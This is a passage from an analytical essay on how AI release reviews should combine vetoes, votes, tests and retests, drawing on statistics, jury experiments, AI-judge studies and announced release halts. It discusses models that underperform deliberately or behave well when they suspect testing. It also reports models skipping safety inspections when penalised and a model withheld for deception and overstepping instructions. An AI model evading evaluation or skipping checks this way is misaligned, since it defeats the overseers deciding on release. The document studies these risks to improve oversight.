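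The standard is hard to meet when the two losses are closer in size. Suppose L/C is 20, a value at which five equal reviewers should decide by majority. One of them becomes a specialist who still objects to 80% of dangerous models but raises fewer false alarms. For the specialist's objection to outweigh four clearances, it must be about 1,005 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so the specialist can wrongly object to at most about 1 safe model in 1,260. To show this with 95% confidence, a company would need the specialist to review about 3,760 safe models in a row without a false alarm, far more models than any AI company has released.

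Symmetrical weights can also give one person too much power. If a specialist is right 99% of the time and four colleagues are each right 70% of the time, the specialist's weight of 4.60 exceeds the colleagues' combined 3.39. With even prior odds and equal losses, the optimal rule is to follow the specialist, even when the specialist clears the model for release and all four colleagues object. A safety veto lets its holder stop a release but not force one.

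Companies have to estimate their reviewers' accuracy from past decisions. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) shows how this can go wrong when there are few past decisions to use. A reviewer who has been right three times out of three has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the formula gives that reviewer an infinite weight, effectively a veto, for a record that may be luck. If another reviewer also has a perfect record and the two disagree, the formula gives no answer. For small samples, the paper analyses a more cautious weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. This weight can never exceed one half, but it cannot take full advantage of one outstanding expert. The paper also gives an optimal rule for people willing to state in advance how accurate they expect reviewers to be.

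The veto and the majority rule are both special cases of weighted judgement, so weighted judgement with the right weights does at least as well as either. But severe AI accidents are rare, and a company may never learn whether many of its reviewers' objections were correct. A fixed rule can do better if the company would otherwise guess the weights, or adjust them after seeing which ones permit a release.

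### Larger panels and chains of approval

Adding reviewers has opposite effects under the one-veto and majority rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the best-known result about majorities, the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its probability of being right approaches one. It approaches one because, by the law of large numbers, the proportion of correct votes settles near each voter's accuracy, which is above one half.

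For example, with eleven reviewers at the original 80% and 10% rates, a majority would stop 98.8% of dangerous models, up from 94.2% with five reviewers, and only 0.03% of safe ones. Under a single-veto rule, the larger panel would stop 69% of safe models instead of 41%, because each added reviewer could raise a false alarm. The theorem also works in reverse. If each reviewer notices only 40% of dangerous models, a majority of eleven stops 25% of them, compared with 32% for a majority of five.

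For a panel of eleven at an L/C of 10,000, the best rule falls between a single veto and a majority, stopping the model after four objections. This rule stops 99.98% of dangerous models, slightly more than a single veto among five reviewers, and only 1.9% of safe ones, compared with 41% under the five-reviewer veto. Six more independent reviewers would therefore remove almost all the false positives without letting more dangerous models through. Sah and Stiglitz proved that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals rises, but by less than the number of new members. Here it rises from five out of five to eight out of eleven. A company that adds independent reviewers but still requires unanimity gives up much of the benefit.

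Reviewers take time and money, and the order in which they work matters. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising decisions. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a *polyarchy*, one approval is enough, and a project that one unit rejects can go to another.

A staged safety review in which every gate can stop the model is a hierarchy. It accepts the same models as a panel that requires unanimity, but it needs fewer reviews because a model that fails at one level does not go on to the next. With the five example reviewers working in sequence, a dangerous model gets an average of 1.25 reviews and a safe one gets 4.1, while a panel would always carry out five. The disadvantage is delay, since each level waits for the one before it, and the models that pass wait longest. In their later paper, Sah and Stiglitz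 found that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when the mix of projects is better or evaluation is more expensive.

A polyarchy leads to the opposite error. If any one of the five reviewers could approve a release, the company would stop only the 33% of dangerous models that all five object to. No company's policy describes its review this way, but several companies with similar models can form a polyarchy without intending to. If five developers each have a similar dangerous model, and each independently has an 80% chance of stopping it, there is a 67% chance that at least one releases it, and a strict veto inside one company does not change what the others do.

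### When reviewers share a mistake

Every result so far depends on the reviewers making their mistakes independently, but in a real safety review they often do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that secret voting does not solve this, because people who never influence one another can still rely on the same evidence, concepts and methods. Five reviewers who read the same test report tend to misjudge the same models.

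In the extreme case, all five reviewers repeat the result of one test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. They then raise either five objections or none, so every rule stops 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the same as a single reviewer would.

A little independence does not help much. Suppose nine times out of ten all the reviewers repeat the shared test, and the rest of the time each judges independently.

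| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous models stopped: independent reviewers | Dangerous models stopped: mostly shared test | Safe models stopped: independent reviewers | Safe models stopped: mostly shared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single veto) | 99.97% | 82.0% | 41.0% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 81.9% | 8.1% | 9.8% |
| 3 (majority) | 94.2% | 81.4% | 0.86% | 9.1% |

The strict rule loses most of its protection, and the majority rule loses most of its ability to filter out false alarms. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) describes the general problem that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. A common formula for that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between the reviewers' errors. Here r is 0.9, so the five reviewers are worth about 1.09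 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses this formula to estimate that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent judges.

Optimal weights also fail if nobody adjusts them for shared evidence. With five independent objections, the probability that the model is dangerous is 99.9%. If all five repeat one test result, the odds should rise by a factor of 8 only once, to 8 to 49, a probability of 14%. Adding up the five weights would count that result five times. An approval chain has the same weakness. If an advisory panel, a chief executive and a board all rely on one test report, their three approvals provide little more than one independent check.

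Adding reviewers does not correct for misleading evidence. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) changed Condorcet's model so that jurors judge only from shared evidence, which each interprets independently. As the jury grows, its majority verdict approaches the best possible interpretation of that evidence. The probability of a correct verdict therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which may be well below 100%.

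Suppose that one dangerous model in ten looks safe on the shared test, perhaps because it deliberately underperforms. The reviewers object to it only as often as they object to safe models. With five reviewers, a single-veto rule now stops 94.1% of all dangerous models and a majority rule stops 84.9%. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, a majority rule would stop only 90%.

With this blind spot, the single-veto rule is best only when L/C is between about 417 and 488, instead of between about 2,500 and 90,000. Above 488, no result from this panel can justify release, because even five clearances leave too great a chance that the test missed the danger. A company that considers a catastrophe thousands of times worse than a delay would need a better test before releasing anything, whatever its voting rule.

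A second testing method can help much more than additional reviewers, but only if the decision rule lets one reviewer's result change the decision. Suppose one of the five reviewers switches to a test that lacks the blind spot but is otherwise just as accurate. Under the single-veto rule, the share of dangerous models stopped rises from 94.1% to 98.7%. Under a majority rule, it rises only from 84.9% to 85.2%, because the four reviewers still using the old test usually outvote the one who found the danger.

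## How different hazards, many tests and repeated attempts change the result

Tests of different hazards can all be right at once, unlike reviewers who disagree about one question, so their results should not be counted as votes. Calling a model safe to release means that its biological risk, its cyber risk and the risk from every other hazard are all acceptable. If any one of them is unacceptable, the model is not safe to release. This justifies a veto for each hazard, as long as the finding is correct and the limit marks a risk that nobody should accept.

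An average can hide a single failure. Suppose a company scores a model on four hazards from 0 (dangerous) to 1 (safe) and releases any model that averages at least 0.7. A model that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 averages 0.725, so it passes. Applying the same threshold to the lowest score would stop it. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives 0.62 and would also stop it, but a model with three perfect scores and a 0.25 would still pass.

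Some published scoring methods guard against good results hiding a bad one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) puts an agent in the low tier only if every dimension has the lowest risk score. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes the highest risk level among related scenarios, so that milder ones do not dilute it. However, the "worst-case" option in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) can still hide one disastrous item among many good ones, because it keeps the lowest score for each test item but then averages those scores over a group of items.

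Offsetting one hazard against another makes more sense when both are measured as actual risks in the same unit. If a safeguard prevents ten expected deaths from cyberattacks and adds five from something else, society as a whole is better off. But a test score of 0.9 only indicates that the model adds little danger of the kind tested, not that it prevents any harm.

### A limit on total risk

Vetoes that apply to each hazard separately miss a danger that is spread over many hazards. Suppose a company accepts up to a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe from each of five hazards, and its model poses a 0.8% chance from each. No veto applies, but if the hazards are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.992⁵, or about 3.9%.

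The remedy is to limit the total risk as well. A total limit of 2% would stop this model, and the company could then reduce whichever risks were easiest to reduce. The separate limits are still needed, because a model with a 1.5% biological risk and a 0.1% risk from each of the other four hazards would pass with a total of 1.9%. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, requires signatories to determine that each systemic risk is acceptable and that the overall risk is too. The companies set the criteria themselves.

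The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to limit each of three hazards from commercial rocket launches (debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 expected casualties per million launches. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 per million for all three combined. A launch with 80 expected casualties per million from debris and almost none from the other hazards would have needed a waiver under the old rule but complies with the new one. The agency kept its separate limits on the risk to any one person, including a limit of one in a million per hazard for expendable rockets.

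Expected casualties from different hazards can be added even if the hazards are connected, but the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how they are connected. If the five 0.8% catastrophes could never happen in the same year, that chance would be 4%, and if they always happened together, it would be 0.8%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) therefore rejects simple addition and recommends modeling how risks depend on one another. The sum is still useful for a veto as a cautious upper bound, because the true chance cannot exceed it if the separate estimates are right.

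The total risk a company allows also depends on how it divides its hazards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios. If a company with a 1% limit for cyberattacks split them into three hazards and gave each a 1% limit, it would triple the risk it allowed from the same model.

A total limit needs numbers that AI companies mostly do not have. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a way to estimate them. Experts estimate the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage that would follow, first without AI and then with a model that reaches certain test scores. A simulation combines the estimates and their uncertainty. The result still depends on expert opinion, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using such limits to inform decisions, not determine them, until the estimates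 improve. Crossing a limit could, for example, trigger more thorough tests or a decision by the board.

Even a sound estimate of one model's total risk leaves out the risk from other models on the market. The industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for cases where several models each add a small marginal risk that passes review, but together add a large one. Companies cannot catch this with their own vetoes if each counts only the risk its own model adds.

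### False alarms over many tests

Each additional test gives a safe model another chance to fail by accident. If 20 independent tests each wrongly flag 5% of safe models, a safe model has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of passing all of them, so a single-veto rule stops 64% of safe models.

To bring the chance that at least one of 20 tests wrongly flags a safe model down to 5%, each test may wrongly flag only 1 − 0.95^(1/20) of safe models, or about 0.26%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that this formula, the Šidák correction, works for independent tests. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by 20, giving 0.25%, and works whether or not the tests are independent.

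Either correction requires stronger evidence before a test result counts as adverse, so each test misses more dangerous models. If safe and dangerous models' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a test that caught 80% of dangerous models with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only 38% with a 0.26% rate. The other 19 tests may not make up for this, since a model that is dangerous in only one way may fail only one test. The company could restore the 80% detection rate by collecting about 2.1 times as much independent test data.

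Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue against strict corrections for multiple testing in studies of how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. They consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm and warn that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks. They want results reported with and without correction, and studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as a fivefold improvement in performance. If a study finds no significant effect, they would still require evidence that any effect lies within limits set beforehand.

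A company can also allow some tests more false alarms than others. If the biological test may wrongly flag 2% of safe models and the other 19 tests about 0.16% each, the total stays within 5%. In the bell-curve example, the biological test would then catch 67% of dangerous models instead of 38%, while each of the other tests would catch 32% instead of 38%. This is worthwhile if a biological catastrophe would be much worse than the harms the other tests cover.

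More elaborate corrections offer limited improvement over Bonferroni. Holm's method first checks the most alarming result against the Bonferroni limit, so under a single-veto rule the two methods stop the same models. The Benjamini–Hochberg method can also count several moderately alarming results together. In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Benjamini–Hochberg detected real differences 26% of the time, compared with 21% for Bonferroni, and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

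Within a single test, the chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of prompts if one harmful answer is enough to fail the model. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 200 difficult prompts and the company considers that rate acceptable. In a test of 520 prompts, the model would have a 93% chance of giving at least one harmful answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if the alternative is a model with twice that rate, a single harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the safer model, because the other would probably have produced more. A veto on one bad answer therefore suits harms that should almost never occur, while for common, milder failures the company needs to set a maximum rate.

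### Retesting until a model passes

Repeated attempts cause the opposite error. If a test catches a dangerous model 95% of the time, the model has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of passing at least one of five independent attempts. If the test catches it 80% of the time, the chance is 67%. A company can make repeated attempts without intending to cheat, by testing each new checkpoint or adjusted setting and keeping the version that passes. Researchers who repeatedly check the data of an unfinished drug trial have a related problem, because each check is another chance to see an effect that isn't real.

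The rule should allow retests, since the first failure may be a false alarm or a fault in the test software, but it should set the number of attempts in advance and specify how to combine their results. For example, a model that fails the first test could be released only if it passes two more. If each test catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and the errors are independent, this would reduce the share of safe models stopped from 5% to 0.5%, while the share of dangerous models released would rise only from 5% to 5.2%. The company must also report every attempt. The European Commission's text requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, which should include the failures.

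After a real failure, engineers usually retrain the model or add safeguards, so the next test examines a different system. The repair may have removed the danger, or it may be superficial and have only taught the model to pass that particular test. Suppose the two are equally likely, a superficial repair always passes the old test, and a real repair passes 95% of the time. After a pass on the old test, there is a 51% chance that the model is still dangerous. A pass on a fresh test that still catches 95% of superficial repairs lowers that chance to 5%.

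The fresh test must contain questions that the engineers making the repair have never seen. If they use its results to guide another repair, it is no longer fresh, and the next attempt needs new questions. A rule for retests should therefore say who keeps the unused questions and forbid training on them. The EU text has a narrower rule that companies may not train on outside evaluators' test runs without those evaluators' express permission. It also requires companies to disclose the limitations of their safeguards, for instance if training on examples of bad behaviour makes later instances harder to find. If a company judged the risk unacceptable, it must repeat the whole assessment after the repair, not only the failed test. This gives it a chance to notice that fixing one hazard has made another worse.

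### Early warnings and safety margins

A test score can fall below the danger level by luck, and a model may become more capable after the test when users find better tools. An early-warning threshold allows for both by requiring action at a score below the danger level. The difference between the threshold and the danger level is a safety margin.

Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks, and a model is dangerous if it can solve at least 60% of such tasks. A model exactly at that level would score below 60 almost half the time. A threshold of 52 would catch it at least 95% of the time. If better tools could later add 10 percentage points, the company would have to catch models that now solve only 50%, and the threshold would fall to 42. The lower threshold would produce more false positives. A model that solves 45% of the tasks now and would solve 55% later would stay below the danger level,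 but it would reach the threshold about three times in four.

The EU text requires a safety margin that accounts for later improvements, tests that did not bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that users might get around. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave this margin out. OpenAI says it uses one and cites its cautious treatment of doubtful cases as an example.

### Screening first, then confirming

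If every early warning caused a long stop, a wide margin would be very expensive. A company can instead use a cheap screen that catches nearly all dangerous models, then give the flagged ones a slower test that rarely flags safe models. The table applies this to 10,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous. It assumes that the screen catches 99% of dangerous models and flags 20% of safe ones, that the slower test catches 95% of dangerous models and flags 2% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

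| Procedure | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped | Slow tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 2 | 1,960 | 0 |
| Slow test only | 10 | 196 | 10,000 |
| Screen, then slow test | 12 | 39 | 2,158 |

Confirmation removes 98% of the screen's false positives because a safe model has to fail twice before the company stops it, but it also gives a dangerous model a second chance to pass. Compared with using the screen alone, the company releases about 10 more dangerous models and 1,921 more safe ones. Confirmation is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model is less than about 194 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Above that ratio, the company should stop a release on the screen's alarm alone, unless it has a more sensitive confirmatory test.

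OpenAI's automated tests and later "deep dives" follow this two-step pattern. If no automated score reaches its warning level, OpenAI's advisory group may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI may therefore never investigate a danger that the automated tests miss. With Astra, OpenAI acted on the first warning, before further tests confirmed it. Acting early protects people while those tests are done, and if the warning turns out to be false, the company loses weeks rather than the whole model.

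A clean screen is weak evidence against very rare harms. If the question is whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, Kaur finds that 520 clean answers reduce the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. Skilled attackers can provide much better evidence. If a team can break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones, one failed attack is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above.

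These calculations assume that the trials are independent, and a model that recognises tests can violate that assumption. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) first considers a malicious model that misbehaves on a random 1% of tasks. About a thousand clean tests would reduce a 50% chance of malice to less than 1 in 20,000. But if the model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, it would pass all thousand for the same reason, and more tests that it can recognise would not make its release any safer.

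## Experiments on groups and AI panels in which one member can block

The calculations so far assume that reviewers report what they see, regardless of what the company will do with the report. Economists studying whether people do this have mostly looked at juries, because many courts convict a defendant only if every juror agrees.

### Why a reviewer might hide a doubt

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who each hold one piece of imperfect private evidence. A strategic juror considers only the situations in which their own vote matters. If conviction must be unanimous, their vote matters only when everyone else votes to convict. The others have then probably all seen signs of guilt, so a juror whose own evidence suggests innocence may decide that it is misleading and vote to convict. When many jurors reason this way, a unanimity rule can produce many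 false convictions, and more with a large jury than with a small one.

A safety review under a single-veto rule is like a jury trial that requires a unanimous vote to convict, with release in place of conviction and a dangerous model in place of an innocent defendant. A reviewer's objection changes the outcome only if no colleague objects, since any one objection stops the release. But if no colleague objects, they have all presumably seen reassuring results, so one reviewer's worrying test result looks like a false alarm. That reviewer therefore has little reason to speak up, and several reviewers who have all noticed the danger may keep quiet for the same reason.

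They will not always keep quiet, because if everyone did, a colleague's clearance would carry no information. Take reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, with half of all models dangerous and both mistakes equally bad. Let s be the probability that a reviewer with a worrying result clears the model anyway. In equilibrium, the other n − 1 clearances exactly balance the reviewer's own evidence:

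((0.7 + 0.3s) / (0.3 + 0.7s))ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.7/0.3

With three reviewers s is 31%, and with six it is 65%. The table shows the resulting errors.

| Reviewers and rule | Behaviour | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, one objection stops | Honest | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| Three, one objection stops | Strategic | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| Six, one objection stops | Honest | 0.07% | 88.2% |
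| Six, one objection stops | Strategic | 18.6% | 48.5% |
| Six, four clearances release | Honest | 7.0% | 25.6% |

Six strategic reviewers who each have a veto make both kinds of error, clearing something unsafe and blocking something safe, more often than six honest reviewers who need only four votes to clear. Under the four-vote rule, no reviewer gains by hiding a doubt.

This result depends on the two mistakes being equally bad. In the earlier example of five reviewers, one objection against four honest clearances justifies a stop if a dangerous release is more than about 2,512 times as bad as stopping a safe model. A reviewer who believes the losses are that unequal should object honestly. Strategic silence is therefore a problem mainly when the rule is stricter than the reviewers think it should be. That can easily happen inside a company, because an employee who would take the blame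 for a delay alone but share the blame for an accident has a much lower ratio in mind than the public would.

The jury model also treats a failure to convict as a final acquittal. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* showed that jurors can have good reason to vote honestly if disagreement leads to a mistrial, or if they can talk before they vote. Most AI companies' stops are closer to a mistrial than an acquittal, since the company can repair the AI model and review it again.

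### Laboratory juries

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the prediction on groups of three and six people. Each group had to decide which of two jars it was drawing from. Each member privately saw one ball, which matched the jar's main colour 70% of the time, the same reliability as in the table above. Groups voted by majority or by unanimity, and some took a straw vote first.

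Individuals behaved roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own ball pointed to innocence. But contrary to the theory, groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both results with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. A rule that lets one person block is very sensitive to mistaken votes. If the six strategic reviewers in the table also objected by mistake to 10% of the reassuring results they saw, they would release 14.6% of dangerous models instead of 18.6%, but stop 68.4% of safe ones instead of 48.5%. Some of the protection a veto gives may therefore come from accidental objections, which also stop many safe models.

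Participants in standard jury experiments know exactly how reliable their evidence is, unlike reviewers of AI models. In *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, Li and Suzuki (2015) left the probabilities out and still found signs of strategic voting, so voting strategically does not seem to require an exact calculation.

Real committees also talk before they vote. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity rules in groups whose members had either common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different outcomes, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion made those differences much smaller and improved decisions under every rule. Participants mostly shared their private information with the whole group.

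For a release committee, this suggests that an open discussion of the evidence may matter more than the number of objections needed to block a release. But the participants lost nothing by sharing what they knew, and they had no product launch to delay. A committee close to a deadline may stop talking as soon as it has the votes it needs. A veto doesn't guarantee a good discussion either. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". A company could avoid part of the problem by having each reviewer write down their findings before anyone knows how the others will vote.

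### Mutual funds

Outside the laboratory, some investment funds let one manager buy a stock alone, while others require several to agree. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds, taking each fund's structure from descriptions by the research firm Morningstar. It used later returns to identify mistaken purchases (errors of commission) and good stocks the funds had passed over (errors of omission).

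Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks. They made fewer errors of commission and more errors of omission, as Sah and Stiglitz's model predicts. In a safety review, an error of commission corresponds to a false negative, where reviewers approve something unsafe, and an error of omission corresponds to a false positive, where they block something safe.

These managers had money and careers at stake, and Csaszar notes that office politics and herd behaviour probably affected them too. The predicted pattern still appeared in their stock returns, even though stock returns are mostly random. The study is weaker evidence than an experiment because funds choose their own structures, and cautious managers may prefer rules that require agreement. An AI company also could not easily repeat it. Researchers can count a fund's missed opportunities because a stock has a price whether or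 not the fund buys it, but nobody finds out how an unreleased model would have behaved in public.

### Panels of AI judges

Developers now often use language models to judge the output of other models. Researchers can give every judge on such a panel the same items, compare the verdicts with human labels, and recount the votes under any rule.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 models to judge comments that AI models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by school students. Human experts had labelled nearly 6,000 of the comments and judged 453 of them bad because they gave incorrect advice or described code that did not exist. Most of the models approved more than 96% of the good comments but caught fewer than a quarter of the bad ones.

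A majority vote did not correct this leniency and caught only 19.2% of the bad comments. The researchers also tried a "minority veto", in which four objections out of 14 were enough to reject a comment. It caught 30.9% of the bad comments (about 140, instead of 87) and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the good ones (about 250).

A true single-veto rule would have caught more bad comments but also rejected more good ones. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the bad comments, so the rule could have caught at most 74%. The judges unanimously passed only 58% of the good comments, so the rule might have rejected as many as 42%.

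The most sceptical judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the bad comments and rejected 16.2% of the good ones. Using it alone would have been better than the four-vote rule if passing a bad comment were more than about 6.4 times as bad as rejecting a good one.

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments were good, and they chose four votes because that rule had the smallest maximum error, 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority. A bad comment that passes and a good comment that fails cancel each other out in such an estimate, but they are two separate mistakes in a release decision. The threshold also came from human labels, which a company would have to collect for its own kind of decision. With more of those labels, the researchers reduced the maximum error to 1.2 points by estimating each judge's error rates and correcting for them.

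Their data also show that a rule must specify how to count a reviewer who gives no answer. About 9.7% of the verdicts were unusable, often because the judge had not followed the required format. The minority veto counted only objections, so unusable verdicts hardly affected it. The majority rule passed a comment only if eight judges approved it, so each unusable verdict had the same effect as an objection, and the rule's maximum error was 14.8 points until the researchers repaired some of the data. A release committee faces the same choice when a reviewer is ill or runs out of time, because a missing answer can block a model's release only if the rule requires approval.

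Judges also differ in how strict they are. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models graded individual statements in answers to questions. Two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed in failing 36.5% of the statements and disagreed about another 22.1%. If either could veto, 58.6% of the statements would fail, mostly because Gemini was stricter. A single-veto rule in effect applies the strictest member's standards, so a company should check whether that member finds more real problems or merely objects more often.

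Judging homework comments is very different from judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and newer models may do better. Still, these AI judges were lenient even though they faced no career risk or launch deadline. Replacing human reviewers with AI models would remove those pressures but might not produce reviewers willing to object.

### Models that make the same mistakes

All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the bad comments. If each had independently caught a fifth of them, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. Their misses overlapped more than that because some bad comments are harder to recognise than others, and models tend to go wrong in the same way.

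*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on an exam of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 failed the same 160 questions, each with nine wrong answers. If the models had guessed at random among the wrong answers, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did.

Using models from different developers does not always make a panel's judges independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so a company that picks the most accurate models for its panel may get less independent judges.

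Correlated errors limit what a larger panel can achieve. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the number of judges mattered less than how strongly their errors depended on one another. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which included a test on toxic text, the second judge reduced bias the most, and judges beyond the third added little. Both results fit Kohli's estimate that nine AI judges were worth about two independent ones.

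Some objections come from the way a question is presented. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that one of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing. The weakest judge changed 32%. Before a company lets an AI judge block anything, it should at least check that the judge still objects after a change like this.

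### Whether a model looks for the problem at all

A veto condition works only if someone looks for the finding that would trigger it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested whether models look, using two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models in September 2026. Each model acted alone, not on a panel, and had to decide whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection. It could deploy at once or first inspect safety evidence, which usually reduced its score. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a halt earned nothing. If the model inspected the evidence and found a problem, it could halt, proceed or partly fix the problem.

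| Model | Inspected the evidence | Halted when the finding called for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 93.8% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 88.0% |

The models responded to serious problems much more reliably than they checked for them. Skipping the check was sometimes reasonable because many scenarios involved only trivial faults, and the models checked more often when the possible harm was greater. The o3 model checked 15% of cases with negligible problems and 89% of cases with severe ones, but that still left about one severe case in nine unchecked.

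In a smaller set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected evidence when doing so lost them no points and had no further consequences. When inspecting lost them 60 points, the inspection rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. With that penalty, if an undetected problem always leads to failure, inspecting is worthwhile only when the chance of a problem is above 40%. Raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% should therefore greatly increase inspection, but across the main benchmark it did so by at most 21 percentage points.

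The most relevant result for a strict veto is that o3 inspected free evidence less often when a finding could cancel the project. Its inspection rate fell from 100% to 40% when Tafveez added a duty to fix any problem and a warning of possible delay or cancellation. The same change lowered Sonnet's rate only to 90%, and the other two models still always inspected. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3's rate recovered to 86%. But in the main benchmark, all four models inspected more often when warned that requesting the report would trigger a mandatory review that might cancel the project than when the evidence was merely expensive. A harsh consequence can thus discourage inspection or make it seem like a required procedure, depending on the model and the wording.

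Human reviewers could respond to the same incentives, but this experiment cannot show how strongly. The points had no real value, and the prompt stated that evidence existed and how many points it would take to see it. A release committee often has to work out which test is missing while colleagues wait for an answer. The simplest protection is to make the inspection compulsory, as a blocking evaluation does.

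Even after finding a problem, the models often proposed a partial fix without specifying what it would involve. An AI classifier labelled 94% of o3's partial fixes and 91% of GPT-5.5's as vague or generic, although its labels for this stage agreed only moderately with those of one of the two human checkers. When Tafveez edited selected cases to make the problem harder to mitigate, all four models halted every time. A stop-until-fixed rule therefore needs to define in advance what counts as a fix. Otherwise, a reviewer who would have stopped the model may accept a promise to repair it later.

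## AI releases that were stopped, and releases that went ahead despite bad findings

In Tafveez's experiment, a model that halted a launch lost only points, but an AI company that halts one may lose customers to a rival. Companies have publicly halted launches only a few times. These cases can illustrate how veto conditions work, but they are too few to show how often such conditions fail. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own accounts. A company can also drop a model without announcing it, so outsiders don't know how many releases have been stopped.

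The table lists the main announced cases in order.

| Model | Finding | Rule or reason given | Who decided | Length of the stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | High-risk areas needed more review | A company cannot take published weights back | OpenAI; its chief executive explained the delay | Less than a month | OpenAI published the weights |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos, 2026 | Strong hacking ability | Safety concerns | Anthropic | Still in force for version 5.1 in September | Approved organisations only, with a safer version for others |
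| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Possible, later confirmed, Critical hacking ability | *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI; it named no individual | 27 days from first warning to release | Public release without the most advanced hacking help |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and overstepping of instructions | It fell short of a "bar" for safety | OpenAI; its head of safety systems explained the decision | Permanent for this version | OpenAI kept the base model for later versions |
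| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | Filters against misuse need improvement | The same | Anthropic; its chief executive announced the pause | No end date | General release on hold |

### GPT-6 Astra

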